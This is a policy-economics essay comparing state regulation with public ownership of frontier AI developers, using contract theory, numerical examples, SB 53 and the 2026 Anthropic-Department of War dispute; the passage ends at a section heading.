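# Regulating private AI developers or owning them: how the two instruments compare on safety

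## What regulation and public ownership each give the state

A government that wants companies to build advanced artificial intelligence safely can regulate them as private firms or own them. Economists have long compared these two approaches in older industries such as electricity, railways and prisons. Much of their theory depends on two questions that also arise in AI: what lawmakers can write into an enforceable rule, and who decides when something happens that no rule covers.

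The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A regulated private developer belongs to private shareholders and is subject to public rules, licences or liability. In a state-owned lab, the government holds a controlling stake.

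US politicians are now considering both regulation and public ownership of AI developers. Members of Congress have drafted three bills that would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). For now, the labs follow a nonbinding White House accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders are both open to partial public stakes, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against public ownership.

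### Why private owners may spend too little on safety

The usual economic case for intervention starts from an externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision that causes it. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the expected damage from misuse of its model by $100 million, of which only $5 million would have fallen on the developer, through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing would leave society $80 million better off, but a manager who serves the shareholders faithfully will skip it because they would lose $15 million.

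A private developer that sells to cautious customers, or employs researchers who would resign over a reckless launch, has its own reasons to spend on safety. But it can be expected to stop when further spending is no longer profitable for its owners, even if that spending would still protect outsiders. With frontier AI, the gap between the spending that is profitable and the spending that would protect outsiders could be large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and most of the victims would presumably have no connection to the company.

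*Privatization, Information and Incentives* (Sappington and Stiglitz, 1987) lists externalities among the standard grounds for government intervention and notes that economists who agree that the state should intervene disagree on how. The state could use regulation to correct a private AI developer's incentives, or it could take ownership from the shareholders.

### Rules, licences and liability

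Regulation gives the state three tools for influencing a private developer. The most familiar is the rule, which requires or prohibits certain conduct and attaches a penalty. SB 53 consists mostly of rules. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency to secure safety.

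A licence is permission that a developer needs before it acts, and the state can attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The draft SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability is often combined with other regulatory tools, and this bill would also set safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

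Rules, licensing and liability differ mostly in timing. Lawmakers write rules in advance for every developer, whereas a licensing official can examine a particular model before its release. Liability leaves the decision to the developer, who knows that a court may later order it to pay damages.

### Where contracts run out

All of these tools depend on what people can foresee, write down and prove. Economists study this problem through private contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher that hires a printer to produce a set number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns something that would make another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the printing press has the right to decide whether to print more.

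Such a contract is incomplete because it doesn't say what must be done in every situation that may arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, and Hart (2017) remarks in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that lawyers knew this long before economists took an interest. His and Grossman's contribution was to ask who has the right to decide what the contract leaves out. They called this right residual control and proposed that ownership consists of it. A contract can hand over specific rights, such as the right to a thousand copies by Friday, but the owner keeps all the others. If the publisher buys the press, those remaining rights pass from the printer to the publisher.

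Some terms are missing from the contract because nobody thought of them, and others because nobody could enforce them. An enforceable term must depend on something verifiable, meaning that either side can prove it to a court. The number of copies delivered is verifiable, so the contract can make payment depend on it. The effort the printer's manager puts into running an orderly shop is observable but not verifiable, since the publisher may see on every visit that the shop is a mess and still have no evidence that would persuade a judge.

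Unlike a contract, a law is imposed by the state, which can amend it without the developer's consent. But legislators can't foresee everything either, and an authority that wants to punish a breach has to prove one. SB 53 takes some account of this by requiring a state department to review the law's definitions every year, with a preference for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The law is also incomplete in a way that matters a good deal for safety. It requires a large developer to describe how it sets its own risk thresholds and how it reviews its assessments when deciding on a release, but it specifies no test result that would block the release, which leaves that decision to the company.

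In Grossman and Hart's terms, regulation gives the state specific rights over a lab, and public ownership gives it the residual rights. Hart uses prisons as an example from government. American contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and recreation in some detail, but he argues that they are seriously incomplete on guards' use of force and staff quality. The company decides those matters in a private prison, whereas the government can decide them in a public one.

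The boundary is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. An official with broad power to refuse a licence can block a release for a reason that no rule listed, which amounts to residual control over that one decision. Sappington and Stiglitz point out that governments have commandeered private firms in wartime, and banks have put pressure on state-owned firms during financial crises. Owning a firm also doesn't mean running it day to day. Members of Congress, like small shareholders in private firms, leave most decisions to managers with local knowledge. Sappington and Stiglitz, who also prove that public production cannot improve on private production under ideal conditions, therefore attribute the difference to how easily the government can intervene. Intervening is usually easier in a firm the government owns. Regulation falls between full public ownership and unregulated private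 ownership.

### Control from outside and control from inside

*A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, distinguishes external from internal control of a firm. External control covers the firm's prices, the quality of its products and its dealings with customers, competitors and other outsiders. Internal control covers how the firm is run, including its staff, its investment and its managers' pay. Firms fall into three kinds, depending on which of these controls the state holds.

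| | External control | Internal control |
|---|---|---|
| Public enterprise | Government | Government |
| Regulated private firm | Government | Private owners |
| Unregulated firm | Private owners | Private owners |

For a frontier developer, external control would include who may use a model, what tests it must pass before release and what the company must tell the public. Internal control would include hiring the safety team, splitting computing power between safety research and the next model, and deciding whether the chief executive's bonus depends on launch dates. The SAFE AI draft would extend regulation partly into internal control. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, let a federal body require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Private owners would keep the company under such a law, but with less internal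 control than the table shows.

Comparing a public enterprise with a regulated private firm isolates the effect of ownership. If the private firm is unregulated, a difference in safety may come from the lack of rules instead. For example, an unregulated lab might release a model without testing it for biological misuse while a state-owned lab runs the test, but a rule requiring the test could have produced the same result. Public enterprises and regulated firms are both subject to government control from outside, but they differ in who controls them from inside. Any safety advantage or disadvantage of ownership itself therefore has to come through internal control. The comparison also has to assume the same kind of government on both sides. Otherwise, the more competent and honest government will do better with either instrument, and the result will reveal little about the instruments.

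### An ambiguous biological test

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer has finished training a new model and plans to release it in three weeks. Its safety team tests whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The model usually refuses or offers only what a textbook contains, but it occasionally gives advice that one of the team's biologists considers dangerous. A colleague thinks that anyone able to follow the advice wouldn't need it. The number of bad answers varies with how the requests are worded and who grades the answers. Only people inside the company know what is needed to interpret the results, including how the team built the tests, how earlier models did on them and which oddities in the logs to ignore.

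The company could release the model on schedule, offer it only to vetted users, retrain it, or spend two more months testing it while a competitor launches.

SB 53 is relevant to this case but does not settle it. The law counts "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological weapon as a source of catastrophic risk, but only if the risk is foreseeable and material, and it excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form. The two biologists disagree, roughly, about whether those conditions are met. If the company is large enough, it must publish a summary of its assessment, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. However, a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation, and an employee who is sincerely optimistic about the risk could write one.

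Much of the case is also hard to verify. A court could establish whether the team ran the tests, when it ran them and what scores it recorded, but would have far more trouble establishing whether the team looked hard enough for problems or interpreted the scores fairly. A regulator could forbid release above a certain score or require a licence, but it would not ordinarily choose the head of the safety team or decide how much computing time the team gets. In a state-owned lab, the government could do both, and could also order the extra two months of testing without citing a rule. Officials might still use these powers badly, and they might find the test results as puzzling as a regulator would.

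In 2026, according to the Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. Many of the details remain classified or in dispute. According to the essay, cloud providers, AI labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision, and it is still unclear who had the authority to release, delay or modify the model.

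## When ownership makes no difference to the outcome

Ownership matters for safety only if a regulated private developer would behave differently from a state-owned lab. In 1987, Sappington and Stiglitz set out conditions under which a government can get from a private producer everything it could get by producing the good itself, even if it knows nothing about production costs. They called this result the Fundamental Privatization Theorem.

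The method is an auction. The government first decides the monetary value to it, V(Q), of each level of output, Q. This value can include avoided harm to outsiders and any concern about who benefits. The government then offers to pay the producer a sum, P(Q), equal to V(Q), and sells the right to receive that payment to the highest bidder. The winner then learns what production actually costs, chooses how much to produce and collects the payment.

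At least two firms must bid, without colluding. They must share the same beliefs about likely production costs. They must also be risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average profit and not about how much it might vary.

The proof works backwards from the production decision. By the time the winner chooses its output, it has paid its bid and can't recover it, so it picks the Q that maximizes V(Q) − C(Q), where C(Q) is the cost. V(Q) − C(Q) is also the net benefit to society, so the firm picks the output the government would have chosen if it had known the cost. At the auction, every bidder foresees this and expects to earn the same amount before subtracting its bid, E[max(V(Q) − C(Q))]. If one firm bids less than that, a rival can profit by bidding slightly more, so bids rise until the winner's expected profit is zero. The government pays out V(Q), receives output worth V(Q) and keeps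 the bid, which equals the whole expected surplus.

Loeb and Magat (1979) had already proposed such a scheme for utilities in *A Decentralized Method for Utility Regulation*. Sappington and Stiglitz applied it to the choice between public and private production.

### An auction for removing hazards

Suppose a government wants a private developer to remove hazards from a new AI model that contains two. Let Q be the number of hazards the developer can prove it has removed. Removing one is worth $100 million to the public and removing both is worth $160 million, so V(1) = 100 and V(2) = 160. Removal will cost either $40 million or $70 million per hazard, with equal probability, and the winner of the auction learns which only afterward. The surplus in each case, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

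| Cost per hazard | Surplus from removing one | Surplus from removing both | Winner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 160 − 80 = 80 | Both |
| 70 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 160 − 140 = 20 | One |

The winning firm removes both hazards if the work is cheap and only one if it is expensive, which is also best for the public. Before the auction, each firm sees an equal chance of an $80 million or a $30 million surplus. Competition pushes the bids up to the average, $55 million, so the state captures the whole expected surplus without learning the cost.

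No fixed rule does as well. An order to remove both hazards would produce an average surplus of $50 million, and an order to remove one would produce $45 million, because neither adjusts to the cost. A state-owned lab could reach the maximum possible surplus of $55 million if its managers learned the cost and acted on it.

The winner breaks even only on average. After bidding $55 million, it makes a $25 million profit if the work is cheap and a $25 million loss if it is expensive. That spread causes several of the scheme's practical problems.

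### Other neutrality results

Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, compares the theorem with the economist Oliver Williamson's opposite argument, that a state-owned firm should never do worse than a private one. A government that owns a firm can copy whatever a private owner would do, including the managers' bonuses, and depart from it only where it can improve the result. If the theorem is also right that a private firm need never do worse than a state-owned one, ownership makes no difference. In the hazard example, the government could pay the head of a state-owned lab V(Q), charge that person the costs plus a $55 million fee, and get the same decisions.

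Schmidt points out that these arguments assume a rational and well-organised government, but not a benevolent one. Neutrality therefore does not guarantee a high level of safety. If officials care little about AI risk, their V will be low, and a regulated developer and a state-owned lab will both deliver only the modest level of safety the officials want.

He also finds that the irrelevance result depends on two assumptions, that the government can write a contract covering every situation the firm might face and that it can make whatever payments the bargain requires. A politician may find it harder to justify a large subsidy to private shareholders than the same subsidy to a state-owned firm, and voters might well object to paying an AI company $160 million to fix hazards in its own product.

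Shapiro and Willig's model, in *Economic Rationales for the Scope of Privatization* (1990), allows for officials who also have goals of their own. Cavaliere and Scabrosetti (2006) describe the model in *Privatization and Efficiency*. A public-spirited body, such as a parliamentary majority, chooses between a minister who controls a state-owned firm and a regulator who oversees a private one. Both officials can see how the firm's activity affects the public, but only the minister learns how profitable the firm is. The private firm's managers report its profitability to its owners.

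In this model, ownership makes no difference if the hidden information doesn't matter, or if raising public money does no damage to the economy. The hazard example shows why the second condition matters. A regulator facing a single developer could skip the auction and pay V(Q). The developer would still remove the right number of hazards, and its shareholders would keep an average of $55 million. If taxes did no damage, that $55 million would be a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders with no effect on total welfare. Real taxes discourage some useful activity, so the regulator has reason to hold such payments down, even if that means accepting less output than would otherwise be best.

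Ownership can also make no difference when firms compete. White (1996) proved that selling a state-owned firm leaves welfare unchanged if the government pays every firm in the market the same, correctly chosen subsidy per unit of output. Lin and Matsumura (2017), in *Optimal Privatization and Uniform Subsidy Policies*, show that this result fails when the firms have different costs, because a subsidy that is right for one firm is then too high or too low for the other. In that case, welfare is highest when the state keeps full ownership of its firm. If foreigners own part of the private firm, some of the subsidy leaves the country, and it is better to privatise the state firm at least partly.

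Frontier developers surely differ in their costs, and some have foreign shareholders, so a uniform subsidy for safety work would probably not make ownership irrelevant. But Lin and Matsumura's conclusion in favour of public ownership depends on the assumption that a fully state-owned firm pursues public welfare, which opponents of nationalisation doubt.

### Bidders and risk

Sappington and Stiglitz knew of no major case in which a government had used their auction. They treated the theorem as a checklist of ways private production can fall short, and they warned that a failed condition doesn't show that public production would do better. Showing that would require a theory of how governments behave, which they did not offer. Laffont (1994), in *Comment on "Public versus Regulated Private Enterprise," by Willig*, supports this caution by arguing that any flaw in how a government manages its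 own firm is likely to reappear when it regulates a private one.

The auction needs competition, and American oil and gas auctions in the 1980s drew fewer than two bidders per tract on average. Frontier AI seems to have more potential bidders. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Broader counts find many more developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, including 79 Chinese and 68 American models. It puts the concentration of developers at about 490 on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000, roughly the score of twenty equal-sized firms.

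Many of those developers are slightly behind the leaders. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares the scores of models that anyone can download with earlier scores at the frontier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the typical gap at about four months. A government that could accept a short delay would have more bidders to choose from, but the US government would probably not let a Chinese company bid for work on American AI security.

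The rules on who may bid in a privatisation are open to abuse. Looking back on the privatisations of the preceding decades, Stiglitz (2008) concluded in *Foreword* that officials in Russia and elsewhere had been able to use these rules to rig auctions. He argued that the temptation is greater in a sale than in the daily running of a state-owned firm, because the buyer gets all the future profits at once.

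Competition is much weaker once a developer has trained a model. In the ambiguous biological test, only people inside the company knew how to interpret the results, and rivals had neither the model nor its logs. If the government auctioned the job of making that model safe, the developer would effectively be the only bidder. In the hazard example, it could bid almost nothing and keep nearly all of the $55 million.

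Even a second bidder would not solve the problem if one firm knew more than the other. If the developer knew that the work would cost $40 million per hazard, while its rival thought both costs equally likely, the rival would stop bidding at $55 million. The developer could win at about that price and keep $25 million. It would keep this gain, which economists call an information rent, only because others can't see what it knows.

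So competition falls moderately short of the condition for the right to train the next frontier model, and far short for work on an existing one. Public ownership wouldn't fully fix this. Sappington and Stiglitz note that a government operation's efficiency is also hard to judge without a comparable producer. They suggest that the government could create competition, at some cost, by hiring several suppliers or setting up its own firm.

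Risk-neutrality is a less serious problem. A firm that disliked the risk of losing $25 million might bid $45 million instead of $55 million, and the $10 million difference would be its reward for bearing that risk. The government could reduce the risk by paying half the cost of the work. That would narrow the gap between the firm's good and bad outcomes from $50 million to $30 million, but the firm would then act as though an expensive hazard cost $35 million to remove. It would always remove both, and the average surplus would fall from $55 million to $50 million.

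Cavaliere and Scabrosetti suggest that this sort of risk may explain why governments supported early railways and electrification, which combined new technology with huge investments. Frontier AI also combines the two. But shareholders in a large company can spread their risk across other investments, much as a government spreads it across taxpayers. Sappington and Stiglitz saw no general reason to expect either type of owner to be more cautious. They add that when risk is spread this widely, nobody has a strong incentive to work hard, whoever owns the firm.

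### Penalties and promises

The auction also relies on the firm to bear its losses. Sappington and Stiglitz give national defence as a case where this fails, because if a private contractor failed to defend the country, the damage would far exceed any bond it could post. The problem is just as severe for frontier AI where the danger is a catastrophe, since no company could pay for the worst outcomes. But a government can't punish the head of a state-owned lab in proportion to a catastrophe either, so limits on penalties weaken incentives under both forms of ownership.

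The government must also keep its promise to pay V(Q). Officials who see the winner make a large profit may decide to tax it away. If firms in the hazard example expected the government to take any profit but leave them with any loss, none would bid more than $30 million. The winner would also have no reason to remove the second hazard when the work was cheap, because the government would take the extra profit.

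American policy towards frontier developers is so unsettled that a developer deciding whether to spend heavily on safety now, in return for payments over several years, could not be confident of receiving them.

Public ownership may make the commitment problem worse, at least when the government has promised not to cover losses. Sappington and Stiglitz argue that governments find it harder to stop subsidising their own enterprises than private ones. As evidence, they compare France's experience with its supersonic airliner to the US rescue of the private carmaker Chrysler, which came only after public hearings and close legal scrutiny. If a state-owned lab overspent on a training run, its managers might reasonably expect the treasury to pay.

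### Valuing and measuring safety

In the hazard example, the government knows that removing the second hazard is worth $60 million. If it mistakenly valued removal at $30 million and set P(2) at $130 million, the developer would never remove that hazard, even when doing so would cost $40 million. The average surplus would drop to $45 million, and the auction would still work without revealing the mistake.

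Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for frontier AI. The two biologists in the ambiguous test couldn't agree on whether the model's advice was dangerous, let alone how much preventing it would be worth. Sappington and Stiglitz expected V to be hard to know when a product is new and its features change quickly with technology, and both are true of frontier AI.

Sappington and Stiglitz also asked why the government doesn't know V. If consumers can judge a simple product for themselves and switch suppliers, the government can leave the matter to private firms. An AI company's customers can't supply the missing information, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the company. Education is a closer comparison. People disagree about what counts as an adequate education, and the answer keeps changing. Sappington and Stiglitz thought this might justify public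 provision with continuing government supervision. On this condition, their reasoning gives some support to ownership. It implies that the officials in charge could change course more easily as they learned, but not that they would know V.

The scheme also works only if the government can verify the safety it is paying for. In the example, the developer could prove how many hazards it had removed. If it could instead pass off one repair as two, it would collect $160 million for $100 million worth of safety. It might also focus on flaws that are easy to demonstrate and neglect the most important ones.

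Measurement may be the condition that frontier AI violates most clearly. The AI Index (2026), an annual report on the field, warns that benchmarks are "saturating": the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. It also reports that frontier labs are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm developers' results. These remarks concern AI evaluation in general. Safety is probably harder to measure than most of what benchmarks cover, because a test that finds no dangerous behaviour may have missed it.

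Outsiders struggle to measure even physical inputs. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have available, so Epoch often has to estimate their computing power from electricity capacity and spending, and it considers many of the results substantially uncertain. A government could require a developer to report its chips, and could presumably count them more easily still if it owned the lab. But chips are far easier to count than hazards, which a state-owned lab would find as hard to detect as a private one would. Sappington and Stiglitz left open which form of ownership works better when measurement is poor.

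A lab also doesn't produce safety separately from everything else. Sappington and Stiglitz mention military equipment, whose manufacturer unavoidably learns military secrets. To control who gets the secrets, the government may have to compromise on how it buys the equipment. AI developers use the same researchers and computing power to make models more capable and to make them safer. A contract that paid only for removing hazards could reward a developer for training a model with more hazards to remove. To avoid this, V would have to cover the model's usefulness, its dangers and the speed of its release together, which would make V even harder to specify.

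### Several governments in one

The theorem treats the government as a single buyer with a single V. A real government contains many people with different aims, and each may control only part of what a firm earns. If a safety agency offers $60 million for removing a second hazard, and the work costs $40 million, the developer gains $20 million by doing it. But if the defence department also offers a $50 million bonus for early delivery, and the work would cause a delay, the developer will leave the hazard in place. Each office may have priced its own goal sensibly without anyone comparing the two goals.

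American AI policy already divides authority in this way, both between California and Washington and among the officials involved in the Fable 5 decision. Leading developers also operate in China, and some of the harm from either country's models could fall on people whose safety that country's government doesn't consider.

Nationalising a lab would move these disputes inside the government, where a president might settle some by direct order, but the same departments would still want different things from the lab. Voters might also limit its managers' pay because they distrust how politicians spend public money. Sappington and Stiglitz thought such limits did little harm to garbage collection but much more to research, where success depends on attracting talented people and giving them a reason to take risks.

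### Events the contract does not foresee

The theorem's remaining condition is that the payment schedule covers every situation that could arise. Few industries are further from meeting this condition than frontier AI, because a contract signed before training would have to price capabilities nobody has yet seen.

Unlike most of the other failures, incomplete contracts can make ownership matter. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, argues that hidden information and hidden effort alone do not. They make good results harder to get, but if a contract could still specify everything that anyone was able to specify, an owner would have no special powers. Laffont agrees that any theoretical difference between a public firm and a regulated private one depends on incomplete contracts.

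Sappington and Stiglitz concluded that public provision is more likely to be better when a task is novel and complex and the government must be able to respond quickly to surprises. They were thinking of national defence, but the description also fits frontier AI closely. They warned that a government able to intervene easily for good reasons can intervene just as easily for bad ones.

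## Who can act when the rules are silent

In the case of the ambiguous biological test, the developer plans to release its model in three weeks. Suppose officials decide it needs two more months of testing. A minister can order the delay that afternoon if the government owns the lab, but a regulator overseeing a private lab has to find another way to delay the release and may not find one in time.

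The regulator could look for a legal power that already covers the case, though SB 53 offers none. Legislators could write a new rule, but a law passed next year would come too late for this model. Otherwise the regulator has to ask the company to wait and offer it something in return.

### Why bargaining is not enough

A regulator can sometimes bargain with a company for a delay. Suppose the delay would cost the company $30 million in lost sales and spare the public $80 million of expected harm. Any payment between those two figures would leave both the company and the public better off, so a regulator with money to spend should be able to buy the delay. Ownership then affects only who bears the cost, not whether the extra testing happens.

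Grossman and Hart's 1986 theory assumes that the two sides always reach a bargain of this kind after the surprise. Ownership still matters in their theory because it affects how much each side invests beforehand. An owner can use the asset without the other side's consent, so it gets more from the bargain, and each side invests according to the share it expects.

Suppose a lab's managers could put $20 million worth of effort into tools that make future models easier to test, and that the tools would be worth $34 million. If the managers own the lab and keep the whole return, they build the tools and gain $14 million. If the government owns the lab and the managers expect to bargain for half the return, they would get $17 million, less than their effort costs, so they don't build the tools. A contract can't reward the investment directly when neither the effort nor the value of the tools can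 be verified. Ownership therefore gives one side more reason to invest and the other side less, and Grossman and Hart would give it to the side whose investment matters more.

Real bargains can also fail outright. Sappington and Stiglitz warn that a government's later bargains with a sole supplier may be inefficient, and that an auction for a contract with gaps may go to the firm that negotiates best afterwards, which may not have the lowest costs. In the testing example, a company that would lose $30 million could claim that it would lose $90 million. The regulator would have three weeks to check the claim and might have no budget for such payments anyway.

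### Easier to intervene, harder to promise not to

Sappington and Stiglitz stress how easily a government can intervene in a firm it owns. Intervention is easy because the government can skip much of the negotiation, legal argument and delay. That helps when a surprise calls for a quick response, but it also makes intervention more likely whether or not it is wise.

State ownership also makes a promise not to intervene less believable. Suppose officials tell a lab's managers that they will leave its research plan alone for five years. If the lab is private, the managers can rely partly on the promise being hard for officials to break. If the state owns the lab, they have little to rely on except the officials' word, and those officials' successors may not feel bound by it.

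Sappington and Stiglitz treat private ownership as a partial substitute for commitment. A government that can't make binding promises can leave the firm in private hands, which makes it awkward for the government to take control. They see a similar problem in letting the public influence a producer directly. Citizens could then monitor both the producer and Congress, but the producer could rely less on any promise Congress had made to it.

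Laffont and Tirole's 1993 book on regulation models how a weak promise can deter investment. A manager first decides whether to make an investment that no outsider can verify. If the government owns the firm, it can later redirect the investment to another public purpose, and will do so if that purpose then seems more valuable, leaving the manager with the cost and no return. A manager who foresees this doesn't invest, and the public loses the investment's net benefit, Δ (its value minus its cost). In a private firm, the shareholders want the return for themselves and can resist having the investment redirected, so it goes ahead.

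A government with good motives can redirect an investment because that is the best use of something that already exists, and still end up worse off than if it had been unable to redirect it. In a state-owned lab, a team might spend a year building tools for examining what happens inside a model, only for a ministry to move the team to cyber defence. The move might be sensible, but other researchers would notice, and some would put less effort into long projects that depend on being left alone. Schmidt finds a similar loss of incentive caused by what an owner learns about the firm's costs.

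Laffont and Tirole find a drawback to regulated private firms too. Their managers answer to a regulator and to shareholders, who want different things, and this conflict weakens the managers' incentives. The model therefore doesn't show that one form of ownership is better in general.

### Weighing a surprise against a lost investment

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a new model has an unforeseen hazard, which will cost the public $100 million if nobody deals with it in time. Suppose also that a state that owns the lab always acts in time, but a regulator, which has to find a legal power to act or strike a bargain, does so only half the time. The expected loss under regulation is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million. Ownership avoids that loss, so it is the better choice only if the investment it discourages is worth less than $10 million.

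The testing tools described above have a net benefit of $14 million (34 − 20). If nobody built them under state ownership, private ownership would come out $4 million ahead. If the tools were worth only $26 million, Δ would be $6 million and state ownership would come out $4 million ahead.

If the hazard would cause a catastrophe costing $10 billion, ownership gains $1 billion on the same assumptions, which is probably more than the net benefit of any one set of testing tools. The size of Δ also depends on what the managers would have invested in. Work that made models more capable but no safer might earn the developer a profit while exposing outsiders to more risk, and society could then be better off without it. But if researchers stop doing safety research because they expect to be moved to other work, the next model may contain more hazards, and 0.2 will be too low.

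The calculation also assumes that the owner wants to intervene. A government might want the model early for military or economic reasons, or its officials might agree with the biologist who thinks the bad answers are harmless. The table shows how the result changes with each party's chance of acting in time. The last column is 0.2 × 100 times the difference between the two chances, before subtracting Δ.

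| Chance that a regulator acts in time | Chance that a state owner acts in time | Gain from ownership ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −2 |

If the owner is no more willing to act than the regulator is able to, ownership gains nothing and still loses Δ. Higher stakes then make the loss larger. With a $10 billion hazard, the loss in the fourth row becomes $400 million.

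A government that owns a lab can order it to launch a model as well as to delay one. If there is a 0.1 probability that the government makes its lab release a model too early, costing the public $60 million, the gain in every row falls by $6 million. A regulator might want the early release just as much, but would find it harder to force one on an unwilling company.

### When a regulator changes the terms

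Private firms have their own version of the commitment problem, which economists call hold-up. A company might forgo a worthwhile investment because it expects a regulator to change the terms once the money can't be recovered.

Suppose a developer is considering spending $500 million on a data centre built to a government security standard. Under the current rules, the centre would earn $650 million after running costs. Once built, it could be sold for only $100 million, because few other buyers need its special features. The regulator could then add conditions until the centre earned barely more than $100 million, and the company would still keep it running, because selling would bring in less. The company would lose nearly $400 million. If it expects this, it won't build the centre, and the government won't get the security it wanted.

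Sappington and Stiglitz trace the problem to specialised assets with few other uses, such as those of regulated utilities. Frontier developers are less exposed than utilities in one respect, since other companies will buy or rent their chips. A trained model is more vulnerable because it earns little if the developer is barred from selling access to it, and its value falls quickly as rivals catch up. Downloadable models are only months behind the frontier, so even a short suspension could use up much of a new model's lead, whether or not the regulator meant to take anything from the company.

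The law requires regulators to allow utilities a fair rate of return on the capital they invest. Sappington and Stiglitz think this makes expropriation harder but not impossible. A regulator can still squeeze a firm through the prices it sets or by deciding which investments count towards the return. The second power is also useful, because it lets the regulator make shareholders pay for the firm's own mistakes while customers share the cost of bad luck.

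No American regulator sets frontier developers' prices or guarantees them a return, so developers have to rely on more general law for protection. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes and to follow a fair procedure before it deprives anyone of liberty or property. Courts can also overturn a federal agency's decision if they find it arbitrary. A developer that fears losing a licence after a costly training run would look to these protections.

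These protections slow down a regulator whether or not it is right. A hearing before an order takes effect gives the company a chance to show that officials are mistaken, but if they are right, it leaves a dangerous model on the market for longer. Stronger protections therefore preserve investment by private developers but make the regulator less likely to act in time.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

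Emergency powers let a government override a private firm without buying it, which gives the government some of an owner's speed. The United States has already used one for AI. According to The Cairo Review, President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters.

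In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, threatened to use the same law against Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

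In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and the company believed that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As the court later observed, the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the Act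 implies that it is essential.

After Anthropic refused, the government chose to exclude the company. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

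Of the two powers, the Defense Production Act would have come much closer to ownership, since Hegseth proposed using it to take over the decision about what the military could do with Claude. Exclusion could punish Anthropic for its restrictions but left the company free to keep them. A government that owned Anthropic could have told its managers to remove the restrictions.

The dispute resembles hold-up in some ways. Before the department demanded new terms, Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance and had supplied dedicated models for national security users. Much of that work presumably had little value to other customers. The company could refuse the new terms, but it would have to give up a good part of what it had built for the government. Other firms considering building models for the government now have reason to account for the same risk.

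### Two courts, two answers

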